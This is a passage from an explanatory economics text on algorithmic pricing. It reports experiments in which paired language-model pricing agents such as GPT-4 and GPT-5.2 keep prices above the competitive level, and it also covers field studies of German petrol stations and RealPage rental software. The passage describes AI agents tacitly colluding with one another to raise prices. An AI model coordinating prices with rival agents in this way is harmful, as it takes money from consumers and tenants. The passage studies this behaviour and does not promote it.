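| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profitability | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1.00 |

Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit made almost no difference to its prices, although impatience should make high prices harder to sustain. Its notes also mentioned price wars more often. Any reference to the future may have led the model to reason more about it.

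Fish and colleagues ran the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, when it was OpenAI's main model. GPT-5.2 is much more capable than GPT-4 but came no closer to the firms' best equilibrium. Two firms that always charged its average price of 1.79 would each earn about 32.5, but the GPT-5.2 pairs earned only 27.19. Their prices must have varied widely between runs, firms or periods, which means many pairs had not settled on a shared, profitable price.

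Fish and colleagues tested whether concern about price wars kept prices up. They returned to earlier points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised prices by about 0.04 on average. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The content of the notes therefore affected prices, but the effect was modest and the original notes rarely mentioned price wars.

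The retaliation was weak. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, a model with the first set of instructions lowered its own by about 0.01 in the next period, and by less after that. If both firms charge 1.80, a one-period cut of 0.10 raises a firm's profit by about 2.8, while a response of that size from its rival reduces its later profits by only about 1.1. Such weak retaliation would not deter a firm that understood the market. Fish and colleagues measured everyday price changes, so a sudden, large cut might provoke a stronger response. But the models may also have kept their prices high out of caution, without being in an equilibrium.

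The instructions also affected profits in auctions. When two GPT-4 bidders valued an item equally, the one-shot equilibrium was for both to bid its full value and earn nothing. Bidders reminded that low bids mean low payments earned 11.5 percent of the item's value on average, and bidders reminded that high bids win earned 0.6 percent. If both had bid almost nothing, they would have averaged 50 percent.

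*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that, when told to value the future, DeepSeek-R1 (a Chinese model with downloadable weights) raised prices to 22 percent above the benchmark, and a more recent closed model raised them to 57 percent above it. The reported figures imply a benchmark of about 1.47, the one-shot price in Calvano and colleagues' market. If the market is the same, the closed model charged about 2.31, far above the price that maximizes joint profit, 1.92. Two firms charging that much would lose so many buyers that they would earn barely more than in the one-shot equilibrium. A very high price can therefore be a sign that firms have missed their best equilibrium.

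Telling the patient models to avoid collusion, without explaining how, brought their prices to 29 percent below the one-shot benchmark. A firm that wants competitive prices can apparently get low ones with such an instruction, but it can't count on getting the one-shot equilibrium price.

Two firms that use the same language model share its prior knowledge as well as a learning rule, and the two copies probably interpret a price history in similar ways. But prices can stay high even when the models differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that pairing a larger model with a smaller one did little by itself to prevent collusion. Fish and colleagues gave two paired GPT-4 models different instructions, and both still charged more than the one-shot price. The one told about undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. Instructions that favour high prices may therefore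 not be the most profitable for the firm that uses them.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set their prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so they used adoption decisions by the brands' headquarters to estimate the effect of adoption.

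Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In an earlier working paper, Assad and her co-authors estimated the increase at 9 percent. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. In the published study, margins in areas with two or three stations also rose only if every station adopted it.

This pattern is good evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had raised margins only by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors and at the first of two rivals to adopt it. But the study does not show how high the stations could have pushed their margins, so the increase is consistent with any equilibrium more profitable than the old one.

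It is also unclear how the coordination arose. Two programs may have learned to avoid undercutting each other, as in the simulations. Or a software supplier may act as a hub for coordination among the firms that use its product, a possibility that Clark and Ershov (2023) consider in an article with the same title. Price patterns alone can't settle the question because they don't show whose software a station uses.

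### Rental software in the United States

The US rental market offers a better test of the supplier's role because Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, identified which program each landlord's management company used. By the end of 2019, management companies had adopted pricing software for about a quarter of the apartment buildings in the data. For nearly all of these buildings, they used RealPage's YieldStar or its competitor LRO, which RealPage bought in December 2017.

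Pricing software can change rents by responding faster to the market, without coordination. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it charged lower rents and filled more apartments than similar buildings that didn't. In the recovery, the buildings with the software charged higher rents and had more vacancies than the others. The recession result is clear evidence of faster responses, since coordination would not have lowered rents.

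Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing neighbourhoods. Where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments. The number of buildings using the other program made no clear difference. If the programs had only helped buildings respond faster, rents and occupancy would have risen or fallen together. However, higher costs in some neighbourhoods could have produced the same pattern as coordination.

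They therefore estimated tenants' demand in ten cities and compared how well two models of pricing fitted the rents. In one, each owner maximised its own profit. In the other, users of the same program gave each other's profits full weight, like the firms with w = 1 in the earlier calculation of costs from prices. Before the merger, joint pricing fitted better among YieldStar users and among LRO users, but they found no clear evidence of coordination between the two groups. After the merger, they could not distinguish full coordination among all of RealPage's customers from competition.

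Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint pricing raised the average markup by about $25 per apartment a month in 2019. With about 4.2 million apartments using the software, that comes to roughly $105 million a month. If all of RealPage's customers had priced jointly, the increase would have been about $53 per apartment.

Landlords using the two programs seem to have coordinated only with others using the same program. Payoff dominance doesn't explain this, because landlords who independently chose their most profitable equilibrium would have no reason to favour neighbours with the same software. Joint pricing also usually isn't an equilibrium of the one-shot game. The pattern suggests that something in the shared software was responsible, although a test that finds no clear coordination between the groups doesn't prove that there was none.

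Calder-Wang and Kim could not examine the software, so they don't know how it produced these rents. The supplier might have programmed it to maximise users' joint profit, or it might have learned to avoid price cuts. The software might also have underestimated how many tenants would leave when rents rose, and so recommended rents that were too high. Harrington has argued that an outside supplier has reason to recommend competitive prices, because landlords would be reluctant to buy software that recommended charging more than was best for them. But if the gains from coordination grow with the number of users, a supplier could use those gains to keep its customers.

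An article from PYMNTS uses a model by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol to explain why the estimated markup was fairly small. When apartment buildings are nearly full, they have little room for tenants who leave a neighbouring building because its rent rose. Each landlord therefore gains little when another raises its rent, and coordinating adds little profit. On this account, a markup of $25 could be close to the most the software's users could achieve.

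Pooling information can also change rents without collusion, since a landlord who knows more about demand may charge a different price even when competing. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, propose a way to separate this effect from collusion. They work out which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords competed in a one-shot game, whatever information they shared. If no plausible costs could explain the rents, then explaining them would require the threat of future punishment.

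The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging an unlawful scheme to reduce competition among landlords. The case settled in November 2025.
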